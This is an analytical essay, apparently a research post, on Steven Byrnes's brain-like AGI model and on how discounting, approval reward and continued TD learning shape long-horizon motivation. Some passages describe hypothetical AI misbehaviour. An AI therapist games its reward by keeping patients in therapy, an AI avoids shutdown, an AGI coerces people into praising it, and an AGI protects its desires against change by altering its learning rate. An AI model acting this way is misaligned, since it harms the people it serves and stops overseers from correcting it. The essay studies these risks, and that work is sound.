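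An ordinary artificial agent would learn just as quickly as a brain if its critic received the same concept as an input. The argument also applies to discounting, because the critic learns the concept's value at the moment of the reward, when there is no delay to discount. Even with a gamma below 1 in the learning rule, the concept would get almost full credit at the first bite, although later training might change that.

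Step-by-step learning still has a place in this account. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes describes how enough repetition transfers valence from a consequence to the action before it. Someone who has often walked to a shelf for candy may walk there without thinking of candy. The walk has gained its own positive valence, and moving the candy wouldn't stop it until the person noticed or relearned. A habit like this can look far-sighted even though the person isn't thinking about the outcome.

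### From the first bite to the order

Byrnes's longest example begins with a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, that he ate two years earlier. He had expected to like it, but his critic and the other predictors had learned nothing about it and forecast only a mild reaction. When he took a bite, the taste signal went to the cortex, which recognised the flavour, and to the brainstem, where innate circuits produced a strong reaction. The Steering Subsystem then sent corrections to the predictors, and from then on the critic's guess was positive whenever the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta" was active.

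That explains why he likes the thought of the cake, but whether he acts on it depends on what Byrnes calls how "real" a thought is. An idle thought of cake is less real than a workable plan to get some, and the plan is less real than the sight of a forkful on its way to the mouth. The critic learns early in life that the most real thoughts often come just before the thing itself, and that less real thoughts often come just before more real ones. This applies to goals in general, so once the cake seems good, every thought on the way to it seems somewhat good too, and the more real ones seem better.

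With made-up numbers, the valences might look like this:

| Thought | Valence |
|---|---|
| Prinsesstårta is nice | 1 |
| I could get one for my birthday | 3 |
| I'll phone the bakery today | 5 |
| I've ordered one | 6 |
| This forkful is about to go into my mouth | 9 |

When an idle thought of cake leads to the idea of getting one for a birthday, valence rises from 1 to 3 and the new thought tends to stay. If the plan dissolves back into daydreaming, valence falls and the brain is more likely to move on. Thoughts therefore tend to progress towards the phone call, because each step forward raises valence immediately. Byrnes compares this to reward shaping, though unlike potential-based shaping it does not guarantee that the best plan stays the best.

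Present feelings can still interfere with plans for later. Byrnes imagines ordering a cake for next week while feeling nauseous. One of the smaller predictors predicts that the call will probably lead to eating, and innate circuitry that is registering nausea lowers the thought's value, even though the nausea will be gone by next week. He may place the order anyway because the critic's positive guess is strong enough, or because he likes thinking of himself as someone with good foresight. A planner that simulated next week accurately would have no reason to hesitate.

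### Fantasies and wandering thoughts

If the critic responds to active concepts, it should value fantasy more than planning. A reader pointed out that looking up a cash machine, as part of a plan to get money, buy eggs and milk, and bake a cake, activates the idea of eating cake far less than vividly imagining the cake does, even though the plan is more likely to produce one.

Byrnes replied that the cortex must contain signals that distinguish workable plans from fantasies, since people can tell the two apart. The critic can use those signals like any others, and it learns early in life that workable plans predict good outcomes better than fantasies do. Fantasies keep some appeal because they sometimes turn into plans and because imagining something pleasant can itself trigger a reward.

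The reply is plausible, but it requires the critic to estimate how likely a thought is to lead to cake, rather than just respond to "cake". How well it can do this depends on experience. Most people have plenty of experience of whether a trip to the shops ends in a meal, but very little of whether a thirty-year plan succeeds. For long plans, the critic would have to generalize from shorter ones.

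Another reader asked why thoughts stay on topic, since someone thinking about cake could switch to another pleasant thought, such as lying under a weighted blanket, and never get anything done. Byrnes answered that the thought of already being under the blanket doesn't have much positive valence, because most of the pleasure comes from getting under it. Few pleasures hold a person's attention for long without effort. But turning an idle thought of cake into a plan raises valence straight away.

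But people get distracted and can return to a plan afterwards. Byrnes gives the example of someone doing maths homework who wonders whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation. A fifth of a second later, an alarm reminds them of an appointment. Ordinary TD learning would use the valence of the appointment as the training target for the square-root idea, although the two are unrelated. Byrnes suggests that the brain briefly stops learning at such moments, so the half-finished plan keeps its value until the person comes back to it. He tentatively attributes this break in learning to a pause in the firing of certain cells in the striatum.

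### The same cake in a minute, a week and ten years

The difference between the two kinds of critic is clearest when only the delay changes. Suppose a cake is worth 10 when it arrives, and the agent takes a step every 0.3 seconds. The last column of the table shows the output of a critic whose only input is the concepts in the thought "I've ordered one", using the made-up valence of 6.

| Cake arrives in | Steps | Value at gamma = 0.99 | Value at gamma = 0.999999 | Value from concepts alone |
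|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 200 | 1.3 | 9.998 | 6 |
| One week | about 2 million | practically 0 | 1.3 | 6 |
| Ten years | about 1 billion | practically 0 | practically 0 | 6 |

Gamma would have to be about 0.9999999993 to keep half of the cake's value over ten years. Lowering gamma to 0.99 in the planning step would not change the last column, which has no steps to discount.

The 6 in the bottom row is based on the assumption that an order for a cake in ten years feels as real as one for a cake in a minute. For most people, the thought of the later cake would be vaguer and feel less real, and the critic would have learned from experience that things promised for the distant future often don't happen. Delay can therefore lower the value, but only through what the thought contains and what the critic has learned about such thoughts. A detailed plan for ten years ahead could score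 higher than a vague one for next week.

Byrnes does think that some of the brain's predictions fade quickly with delay. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* proposes a very steep "discount rate" for predictions of bodily reactions and a much gentler one for valence. His example is someone whose crush will date them only once they have a proper job. Two months later, when that person is spell-checking a cover letter, the hope of romance still gives the task some positive valence, or they wouldn't be doing it, but the task no longer makes their heart race.

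The psychologist Anthony Dickinson had an experience that fits this distinction. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he tasted the fruit. As Byrnes explains it, the idea of watermelon still had positive valence when Dickinson was far from the stalls, and the prediction of nausea became active only when he was close.

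In a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine, rats learned while hungry to press a lever for access to food. When they were full, they still pressed the lever often but didn't then open the flap in front of the food. Their lack of hunger affected the action nearest to eating but not the one a few seconds earlier. Byrnes takes this as support for the idea that bodily predictions fade steeply, though he notes that the flap may have smelled of food. In a January 2026 update he added that he had oversimplified, because some bodily predictions in people do seem to respond to distant prospects.

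### Does the brain discount at all?

In an online discussion of reward functions, Byrnes wrote that he doesn't think biology contains any exponentially discounted sums of future rewards. In his account, a person has an idea, such as going to the candy store, and acts on it if it seems good enough. The idea brings to mind the concept of eating candy, which is already motivating because it has tended to come just before a reward. People may also predict how they will feel later, but Byrnes regards this as an optional, special case of the same process.

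He accepts that the brain may treat some delays differently from others. He lists time-discounting among the ways AI researchers modify the basic TD circuit and says the brain may use some of these modifications, but he leaves them out to keep his model simple. In another discussion, he wrote that the brain probably does have an adjustable parameter related to time-discounting, even if it works somewhat differently from the one in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* puts "discount rate" in quotation marks because he doubts that the brain's mechanism resembles the one in machine learning at all.

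These statements are compatible, but the concession is large. A brain could lack exponentially discounted sums and still have a parameter that makes distant outcomes count for less, and that parameter might limit the effective horizon as much as gamma does. Byrnes's model leaves this parameter out, so it can't be used to determine how strong the effect is. It does describe how an outcome ten years away could influence a choice without being discounted over a billion steps.

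### What Byrnes leaves open

Much of the account is still informal. Byrnes says he has only run through the predictor circuit in his head, not simulated it, though he is optimistic that it behaves broadly as he describes. The all-or-nothing switch is also a simplification, as he expects the real circuitry to blend the critic's guess with its own calculation in changing proportions.

The planning stage is even vaguer, and Byrnes says he has no particularly rigorous model of it. He used to be more definite about what makes a thought "real", but he came to doubt that position after the objection about fantasies. In January 2026 he rewrote the passage to leave the question open. He thinks the answer probably involves how strongly a concept is active, along with other signals that neuroscientists have yet to identify.

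The argument relies mostly on temporally extended concepts, which belong to the cortex's world model. Byrnes leaves that model largely unexplained, partly because he would rather nobody worked out its details until AI safety research has made much more progress.

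## The motivational argument: reward attached to abstract goals

A critic that rates whole thoughts will rate a plan highly only if something in the plan already seems good. In the cake example, a single bite two years earlier was enough to make the cake seem good. But people also spend years working towards things they have never had, and a memory of the reward can't motivate them in those cases.

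Byrnes discusses such a case in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). An 18-year-old decides to become a doctor in 15 years and immediately takes a chemistry class. Byrnes calls the discount factor "clearly irrelevant" here, because the student has never become a doctor before. He argues that something must make the chemistry class attractive now, and that this is almost always other people's approval, real or imagined.

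### Fifteen years in steps of 0.3 seconds

Fifteen years last about 473 million seconds, or 1.6 billion steps of 0.3 seconds. For the discount horizon, 1/(1 − gamma), to be that long, gamma would have to be

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{1}{1.58 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1 - 6.3 \times 10^{-10}$$

Many machine-learning programs store numbers in a 32-bit format that would round this to exactly 1.

The required gamma looks absurd mainly because the steps are short. Over a year it reduces a reward's weight by only about 6.5%, which is an ordinary discount rate in economics. For an agent that took one step a day, a gamma of 0.9998 would give the same horizon.

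The student's lack of experience is a better argument. If TD learning carries value back one step per attempt, it would need 1.6 billion medical careers to reach the chemistry class, and raising gamma wouldn't speed this up.

However, an agent with a world model can plan for a reward it has never received. The agent that Lamont and colleagues tested knew the rules of its environment in advance, and its discount factor still determined whether it set out for the large reward. The discount factor is irrelevant to the student only if the brain doesn't plan by adding up discounted future rewards. Byrnes believes the brain doesn't plan this way, but the example can't establish that.

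### Approval Reward

Approval Reward is Byrnes's name for an innate reward that depends on how other people seem to feel about us. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. In his example, he feels good if Zoe seems to feel good while they are talking, and bad if she seems to feel bad. The response generalizes to times when Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think. Byrnes believes this happens thousands of times a day in most people, and that it explains much of their pride, status-seeking and respect for social norms.

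In most artificial agents, thinking about something doesn't produce reward. *Social drives 1* (2025) uses spiders to explain why evolution might have built people differently. Innate circuitry can detect a big spider in plain view, but it can't directly detect one hidden nearby. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people could feel better by closing their eyes and would learn not to worry about hidden spiders. Byrnes's solution is a learned predictor that feeds into the innate circuitry. The predictor learns to respond to visible spiders and then also responds to the thought of a hidden one, which causes the circuitry to send a real negative reward. Similarly, someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment gets the reward then.

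Approval Reward can therefore arrive as soon as a person takes a step towards a remote goal. Byrnes gives the example of someone saving money to buy a car in three months. Saving is unpleasant in some ways, but the person also feels proud and tells friends about the plan, or imagines telling them. Suppose each week's saving takes away 2 units of reward in lost pleasures and adds 3 in pride. Even someone with a gamma of 0 would save every week and end up with the car. If pride added only 1, they would stop, unless the thought of the car made up the difference.

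*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes two ways a goal can become a source of pride. In Byrnes's example, a man becomes a proud wine connoisseur. His friends may admire connoisseurs, so he imagines their approval when he acts like one. Or he may love wine, come to admire other people who love it, and then feel proud of resembling them. The student's pride could likewise start with a family that respects doctors or with a fascination with biology.

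Byrnes offers informal evidence that approval motivates most long plans. He observes that people are suspicious of anyone who starts a long plan that nobody would admire. His example is earning to give, which means taking a better-paid job in order to donate the money. He says most people assume the donor really wants the perks and status, and that the practice has become more common now that a community admires it. This suggests that people expect each other to have social motives, but it doesn't show that long plans need them. The community may also have spread the practice partly by telling people about it.

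The biology is also uncertain. Byrnes proposes that the brain marks another person as friend or enemy, which determines whether their happiness feels good or bad. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), he says that, to his knowledge, nobody has yet found the neurons responsible for this marking.

But the idea that pride guides decisions doesn't depend on his theory. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Pride* starts from the premise that our foraging ancestors depended on other people's willingness to help, so they had to weigh an action's direct benefit against its social consequences. Pride and shame may be how the mind conveys its estimate of those consequences when a person is deciding what to do. If so, pride already contains a forecast, much like the overseer's approval in Farquhar and colleagues' training method.

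### How a distant goal can motivate someone now

Besides approval from a friend, the first step can be attractive because thinking about the plan triggers reward, because reaching a milestone brings reward, or because the critic has learned to value the goal. The effective horizon depends on something different in each case.

If thinking about the plan triggers reward, the delay doesn't matter in itself. The student can be as proud of starting 15 years of training as of starting 15 weeks, even with a discount factor of 0. The limits on how far ahead the student cares are what they think about and whose approval they imagine.

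Suppose the student learns that there will be no jobs for doctors in 15 years. If they imagine parents who know this too, the pride may fade and they may drop the class, in which case an outcome 15 years away has changed their choice. But if their real parents haven't heard and keep praising them, they may stay in the class. Approval depends on how a plan looks to the people judging it, who may be wrong about where it leads. People can also be wrong about what would win approval. In *Valence & Liking / Admiring* (updated 2026), which he now considers largely outdated, Byrnes suggests that people sometimes upend their lives to impress idols who wouldn't be impressed.

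Milestones bring reward only when something happens, such as a good test result, so gamma limits how far apart they can be and still motivate work. Suppose a student makes one decision a day with a gamma of 0.9, and an evening of study has a reward of -1. A test result with a reward of 3 is worth 1.05 from ten days away, so the student studies. From eleven days away it is worth 0.94, so they don't. With a test every week, this student could study for 15 years and become a doctor, but their effective horizon would still be about ten days. They would be studying for the tests, and would continue as long as the tests did, even if medicine disappeared as a career.

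The critic can also value the goal itself. *Social drives 1* defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. The student has never been a doctor, but the idea of being one may include things that have already brought reward, such as helping people or solving problems. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, explores the related process of conditioned reinforcement, in which something becomes rewarding by being associated with an existing reward.

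The effective horizon then depends on what the concept covers. "Being a doctor" applies equally well to being one next year or in 15 years, so the value the critic assigns to it needn't fall with delay. But the critic has to generalize from other experiences, which may be a poor guide to a doctor's life.

Some of the value an idea gains by association may also fade. Byrnes once thought that a person who admires a skateboarder would come to like the idea of skateboarding by association alone. He changed his mind in 2025 because thinking about the skateboarder brings a reward that thinking about skateboarding oneself doesn't, and he expects the critic to learn the difference.

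### When a means becomes an end

People usually approve of a step because they think it will lead to a good outcome. In reinforcement learning terms, they are estimating its value, and Approval Reward turns that estimate into a reward. This risks making the step worth repeating for its own sake.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can go with a three-state example. An agent starts in a common state, where it has only a small chance at each step of moving on to an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a means. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which is what its designers want. After reaching the terminal goal, it returns to the common state.

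Suppose the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step, and the designers mistakenly reward the instrumental goal because it leads to something good:

| State | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 100 |

Under the true rewards, the best policy is to keep moving, which earns an average of 0.97 per step. Under the mistaken rewards, moving earns about 1.03 per step and staying at the instrumental goal earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any mistaken reward above 0.99 would have the same effect, although 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward for the terminal goal.

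More patience wouldn't help this agent, because it already maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, without any discounting. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward leads to the worst result if the final reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. The proof covers only this example, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely reach the most rewarding states and can easily return to unrewarding ones that lead there. Human careers are often like this, since a person can talk about becoming a doctor many times but qualifies only once.

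Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. If the AI is rewarded for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, it earns the most reward by asking for one-minute successes indefinitely. In another of their examples, the designers want an AI to shut down and reward it for steps toward doing so, which gives it a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

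Designers can make this mistake without choosing any rewards by hand. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a robot that should reach a treasure. When people compare two short paths that both stop before the treasure, they tend to choose the one that gets closer. A program built on the assumption that people care only about the reward along the path will assign reward to getting closer in itself. The remedy Van Roy describes is to score each path by its rewards plus the value of the place where it ends, and to learn the two separately.

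Potential-based shaping avoids the trap by subtracting the value of the state the agent leaves, so standing still earns nothing extra. Human pride may have a similar safeguard. In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes suggests people may get used to admiration and then enjoy it only when it exceeds what they expect. A student who has heard the same praise for three years would then need to make progress to feel proud again.

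### Progress and custom as rival explanations

The student's good feeling could come from the critic rather than from approval, because in Byrnes's own model a thought's valence rises when a vague wish becomes a workable plan. Similarly, someone who takes up exercise in old age may enjoy the sense that it is working, whether or not their children approve.

Gamma's role depends on which explanation is right. Approval Reward would motivate an agent even with a gamma of 0, because the reward is immediate. A sense of progress is an estimate of value, so it can extend no further ahead than the critic's estimates do. If the critic had learned only through discounted steps, taking a chemistry class would hardly feel like progress towards a medical career.

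Approval and a sense of progress are hard to tell apart because approval can be imaginary. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says people can be motivated by how they would appear to Jesus or to a cartoon character. If any imagined observer will do, almost any satisfaction with a plan could count as approval. A useful test would be a plan that the person believes nobody they admire would respect, such as secretly saving up for something embarrassing. If they still enjoyed watching the savings grow, a sense of progress would be the better explanation.

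Most long plans may also be customs, which people learn from those around them rather than work out for themselves. An 18-year-old may apply to university because school, family and friends all treat it as the normal thing to do, not because they have reasoned backwards from a picture of life at 33. The university's brochure even lists which classes to take. Ordering a cake for next week could be a custom too. Someone who has never seen people order food so far ahead might love cake just as much and never think of doing it.

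If so, much of people's apparent foresight comes from culture. People copied customs that helped others succeed, so a custom can serve a distant goal that its followers never think about. If the distant outcome changed, they would respond only after the custom, or its prestige, had changed.

Custom explains ordinary careers better than it explains plans nobody has made before, although even a new plan may combine familiar routines. Custom is also compatible with Approval Reward, since people could learn a plan from others and follow it for their approval. Byrnes says one way to make people more "agentic", meaning readier to pursue unusual plans, is to show them that others will approve.

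A reader of *Social drives 2* argued that approval could keep people punishing rule-breakers once the practice existed, but couldn't start it. Byrnes replied with a two-step model in which people first come into conflict for non-social reasons, such as one sister wanting pizza and the other sushi, and everyone then learns what anger reveals about a person's preferences. Similarly, some people may have had to value healing for other reasons before anyone could win approval for choosing medicine.

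### Would an AGI without Approval Reward plan for years?

Like other human social instincts, Approval Reward would be missing from a brain-like AGI unless its programmers deliberately included it. Byrnes adds that copying the human mechanism might not be enough, because an AGI wouldn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. An ordinary reward for good behaviour would be a poor substitute. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes would expect the robot to want to be noticed following the rules, but to take no pride in following them.

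He nevertheless expects an AGI without Approval Reward to have preferences about the future and to make its decisions mainly to satisfy them. This is hard to reconcile with the doctor example, because if the student goes to chemistry class for approval, a student without Approval Reward should stay at home. If the student goes mainly out of custom, human careers are even weaker evidence of how far ahead a brain-like learning algorithm would plan without a culture to copy.

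Byrnes could answer that approval is only one source of motivation. In a 2025 addition to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, he proposes as a general rule that either an action has regularly come within about a second of an innate reward, or the person is doing it to achieve something they have consciously in mind, as when they climb the stairs to fetch a sweater. The second case doesn't require approval at any step, as long as the goal itself has value.

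An AGI could have an abstract goal. Suppose programmers reward it whenever a company's bank balance rises. The idea of a higher balance is active just before each reward, so the critic learns to value that idea. A plan for a factory that will pay off in 15 years includes the same idea, so the critic can rate the plan highly without anyone's approval.

A plan to cut costs this week and a plan for a factory that pays off in 15 years both include the idea of a higher balance, but the first feels more real. The AGI would choose the factory only if its critic rated the large, distant gain above the small, immediate one. Its experience would include many gains that came soon and none that took 15 years. The critic might learn that bigger gains are better whenever they come, or that only imminent gains lead to reward. Learned value therefore makes a 15-year horizon possible without approval, but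 by no means certain.

The closest human comparison is people with little Approval Reward, which Byrnes thinks includes many sociopaths. He thinks some of them resemble the AGI he expects in certain ways, pursuing consequences whether or not others admire them. If he is right, a human brain can sustain long plans without Approval Reward. But his evidence is anecdotal, and he also thinks some sociopaths have a strong drive for dominance, which could provide immediate rewards.

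Byrnes compares Approval Reward to curiosity and play, which people enjoy for their own sake, though an ideal planner would do them for their consequences. A sufficiently good planner might therefore not need Approval Reward. But it would still need to care about the consequences, and the dispute is over how an AGI would come to care about distant ones.

In a discussion below *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes points to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, as an AI that already maximizes ruthlessly. AlphaZero doesn't need approval, but it learns from the undiscounted result of each game, so its foresight comes from the kind of training that Byrnes considers irrelevant to the student.

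If an AGI did acquire a desire about the distant future, it might keep that desire more firmly than a person would. People generally accept that their goals will change, which Byrnes attributes to Approval Reward. If the student's friends would admire a switch to teaching, the student can switch without regret. An AGI that simply wanted a certain outcome in 15 years would have a reason to preserve that desire, because losing it would make the outcome less likely.

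But wanting to keep a desire may not be enough to keep it. *Social drives 1* says that the brain soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward, and an AGI building its factory might wait years for the first profit.

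## Whether continued learning brings the discount factor back

Continued learning is a serious difficulty for Byrnes's account, because an AGI that spent years building a factory would keep learning while it waited for the first profit. The critic can attach value to "I'm getting lunch" at the first bite, when there is no delay to discount. But the concept is also active during the bus ride to lunch, and the critic is still learning then. If its learning rule has a discount factor (gamma) below 1, each moment on the bus without food slightly lowers the concept's value, so discounting may return.

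In a simple case, a line of algebra gives the size of the effect.

### One concept and one number

Suppose the critic's only input is a single concept with value V. The concept stays active for N steps and ends with a reward R, after which the critic expects nothing more. On each of the first N − 1 steps there is no reward and the concept is still active a moment later, so the TD error is gamma × V − V. On the last step the error is R − V. The value stops drifting when the errors add up to zero:

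$$(N-1)(\gamma V - V) + (R - V) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{R}{1+(N-1)(1-\gamma)}$$

The concept's value settles at R/2 when the discount factor gamma is 0.99 and N is 101, but at R when gamma is 1, regardless of how long the wait is.

Discounting does come back, then, but in a milder form than usual. The table uses a gamma of 0.99 and steps of 0.3 seconds.

| Wait before the reward | Share left after ordinary discounting | Share left in the concept's value |
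|---|---|---|
| 100 steps (30 seconds) | 37% | 50% |
| 1,000 steps (5 minutes) | 0.004% | 9% |
| 10,000 steps (50 minutes) | practically 0 | 1% |

The formula is the hyperbolic one that Lamont and colleagues gave one of their agents, with 1 − gamma in place of κ. Psychologists often use the same form to describe people's choices.

Part of the loss comes from the learning method. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, explain that one-step TD learning treats all moments that look alike as a single state. Here, that state seems to have a 1 in 101 chance of ending at each step. A learner that waits for the reward and averages the discounted returns it got avoids this mistake. With equal weight on every step, it would value the concept at 0.63R instead of 0.5R. For a wait of 1,000 steps, it would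 give 0.10R and one-step TD would give 0.09R, so nearly all of the loss there is due to gamma.

Even in a simple problem, learning can suffer badly when the critic can't observe everything that matters. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analysed an agent that observes and controls one quantity while a hidden one affects it. The best policy available to the agent was 10.4% worse than ideal control. Actor-critic learning settled on a policy 35% worse than that best available policy, because the critic attributed the effects of the hidden quantity to the observed one. Giving the agent a memory didn't help, but making it look further ahead before relying on its own estimates did. For the lunch concept, looking further ahead would correct the value from 0.5R to 0.63R, but it couldn't remove the discount, because the discount is part of what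 the critic is learning to predict.

The same concept usually covers waits of different lengths, and the average wait sets its value. Suppose nine lunches out of ten come after 100 steps and the tenth after 1,100. The average wait is 200 steps, so the value of "I'm getting lunch" settles at R/3, which applies on slow days as well as quick ones. Gamma makes a kind of goal less attractive if it has taken a long time on average, but it doesn't penalize a particular plan for taking longer than usual. A lunch ten years away would also start at R/3 if the thought of it were otherwise the same.

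### Fading during pursuit

Values settle in this way only after many repetitions, but most people train for a career once, so how the value changes during that training matters more for them. Each step without reward lowers V by a fraction alpha × (1 − gamma), where alpha is the learning rate. With alpha at 0.001 and gamma at 0.99, V loses one part in 100,000 per step and falls to 37% after 100,000 steps, or about 8 hours of active thought. A student who thought about becoming a doctor throughout a 40-hour week would end it with less than 1% of the original motivation.

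The value fades too fast for a career, but a thousand times more slowly than the 30-second discount horizon would suggest, because alpha slows the fading. Suppose the student spends 2,000 hours a year thinking about medicine for 15 years, or 360 million steps. With the same alpha, half of the value survives if gamma is about 0.999998. The discount horizon is then only 43 hours, so an agent that planned by adding up discounted rewards would give almost no weight to a reward 15 years away.

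But a concept's value fades slowly only if the critic learns slowly, and one attraction of Byrnes's account is that the critic can learn from a single lunch. With alpha at 0.5 and gamma at 0.99, a concept loses half its value in 138 steps, or about 41 seconds, so someone who discovered a wonderful restaurant one day would lose interest in it on the bus the next day.

Memory replay could help here. In a discussion of fear, Byrnes suggests that memory might replay an important event ten more times over the following day. If the pleasure of a cake lasts ten seconds and memory replays it ten times, the critic gets about 370 updates from one cake. Even with alpha at 0.001, that would bring the concept to roughly 30% of its full value. The critic could also learn faster from rewards than from waiting, though nothing in ordinary TD learning makes it do so.

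### Thoughts that include the delay

People generally know whether a cake is coming tonight or next year. If the agent's thought of a cake likewise includes the delay, the critic can learn how value falls as the delay grows. With gamma at 0.999999, a reward a day away keeps 75% of its value and a reward a week away keeps 13%. After enough cakes at each delay, the critic's estimates would come close to those figures, and ordinary discounting would return for every delay the agent knows well.

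The critic would have to extrapolate to value a cake 15 years away, and the result depends on how it does so. If it has learned that value shrinks by the same proportion each day, it will give the distant cake almost no value. If the thought only marks rewards as "soon" or "a long way off", and a week already counts as a long way off, the distant cake keeps 13% of its value, the same as next week's. If the critic extended a straight line through the two known points, the value would reach zero after about eight days and then turn negative, so it would treat any later cake as something to avoid. Gamma produced the values at one day and one week, but it doesn't determine which of these patterns the critic will follow.

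Better learning methods may push an agent to track delays. Allen and colleagues train two value estimates that differ in how much they assume the agent can see everything relevant. The estimates agree when that assumption holds and almost always differ when it fails. Training an agent to reduce the difference often improved its performance in tasks where it couldn't see everything, and never made it worse. An AGI trained like this might learn to track how much longer it had to wait, because that makes its value estimates more accurate. Its critic would then discount familiar delays more exactly.

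### Learning that switches off

Byrnes proposes breaks in learning during moments of distraction, which he calls "sporadic power outages". These breaks would prevent some of the loss. Without one, a shift from a promising plan to a neutral thought would produce an error of −V. With gamma at 0.99, that one interruption would do as much harm as 100 steps of waiting.

Outages would also mean that only time spent actively thinking about a plan counts towards the wait. Someone who thinks about a holiday for two hours in total during the month before it spends only 24,000 steps on it, not 10 million. With alpha at 0.001 and gamma at 0.99, the plan would lose 21% of its value over the month. Outages would help the student less, because a plan still loses value while the person is working on it.

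The biological evidence for outages is weak. Byrnes attributes them to pauses in cholinergic interneurons, cells that release acetylcholine. He cites a review by Zhang and Cragg (2017), *Pauses in Striatal Cholinergic Interneurons*, which describes the functions of these pauses as "still elusive" after more than 20 years of study. Later work suggests instead that a pause helps to switch learning on. Reynolds, Avvisati and colleagues (2022) report in *Coincidence of cholinergic pauses, dopaminergic activation and depolarisation of spiny projection neurons* that connections in the striatum change when a pause coincides with dopamine activity and with activity in the receiving cell.

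*Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning in a computational model* adopts this view as a hypothesis. Its model of the striatum learns only in brief windows, which often open when the context changes. If the brain works like that, steady work on a plan might cause little fading. With one 0.3-second window a minute, the 8 hours of active thought in the earlier example would become about 1,700 hours. But learning would then happen just when attention shifts, which is when Byrnes needs it to stop.

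Even the link between pauses and learning is in dispute. Duhne, Mohebi and colleagues (2024), in *A mismatch between striatal cholinergic pauses and dopaminergic reward prediction errors*, recorded striatal cholinergic cells in rats making decisions and found that the pauses did not coincide with dopamine's error signals. People return to half-finished plans, so something must protect the value of those plans, but it may not be this mechanism.

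### Renewed and frozen desires

Rewards along the way could keep a goal's value from fading. To hold that value at 1 with gamma at 0.99, the agent needs an average reward of 0.01 per step while it pursues the goal. Approval Reward might supply this, since Byrnes thinks it arrives thousands of times a day. If it came 2,000 times in 16 waking hours, or once every 96 steps, each reward would have to be about 0.96, almost as large as the goal's value. With gamma at 0.9999, 0.0096 would be enough. Either way, the goal would keep its value because of the approval, not because of what happens in 15 years.

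Some desires might also stop changing. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes separates an AGI's learning about the world from the process that shapes its desires, which he takes to be TD learning or something like it. The longer that process runs, the more closely the desires match the reward function, including its faults. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the AGI might kidnap people's families to force them to praise it. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. Under-sculpting is the opposite problem, where the AGI acts on desires that reward no longer corrects.

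Programmers could deliberately freeze a desire. For example, they might find the concept of human flourishing inside the AGI, mark it as strongly desirable and change the learning rule so that its value never fades. Byrnes thinks human compassion works partly like this. In his account, the brain updates its detector for other people only when someone is physically present, so people don't learn to stop caring about friends who are away.

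An AGI could also protect its desires by avoiding experiences that would change them, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so he won't become addicted, or by altering its own learning rate. In one of his examples, a man leading a years-long nuclear disarmament project turns down a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. An AGI could likewise refuse to let discounting weaken its interest in the factory.

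Once a desire is frozen, gamma in the learning rule no longer affects it. Programmers who wanted to limit foresight by lowering gamma would therefore have to keep the AGI's desires open to change, which brings back the risk of over-sculpting. But freezing may lock in desires that depend on what the AGI happened to learn first, and a vague concept such as human flourishing may change meaning as the AGI learns more about the world. Byrnes thinks stopping all desire updates at a fixed time is too crude, but he offers no solution. He doesn't expect the loss of capability to rule out selective freezing, because the AGI can keep planning without new desires, although it can't form new habits without them.

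### Critics that don't discount

The objection depends on a gamma below 1, and Byrnes's switch critic has no gamma. Its value for a single concept would settle at R however long the wait. That doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows whether the brain's critic works that way or whether an AGI's programmers would choose to copy it.

They could also choose average-reward learning, in which an agent maximizes its average reward per step. According to *Burning RED* (2024), researchers have left this approach largely unexplored and concentrated on discounted tasks and tasks that end. Its TD error has no gamma, but it subtracts the agent's usual reward per step, r̄, because time spent waiting is time the agent could have used to earn rewards elsewhere. The errors for a single concept then add up to zero at

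$$V = R - N\bar{r}$$

If the agent usually earns 0.01 per step, a reward of 10 is worth about 9 when N is 101 and nothing when N is 1,000. Waiting still lowers a reward's value, but a reward a thousand times larger justifies a wait a thousand times longer. Under geometric discounting, the same increase in the reward would extend the wait by only a fixed number of steps.

### Familiar and unprecedented delays

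The discount factor matters for delays that an AGI has often experienced, if the critic keeps learning during the wait and other rewards don't make up for the lost value. If the AGI's thought of a goal includes the delay, the critic can discount each wait separately. Otherwise, the discount factor lowers the value of each kind of goal according to how long that kind usually takes.

If a delay is longer than any the AGI has experienced, gamma affects the decision to start only if the AGI's thought includes the delay and the critic extrapolates the fall in value it learned from shorter waits. Otherwise, gamma acts later, by making the goal's value fade as the AGI keeps learning. Gamma then matters if the time spent in active thought is long compared with the discount horizon divided by alpha, and if nothing renews or freezes the goal.

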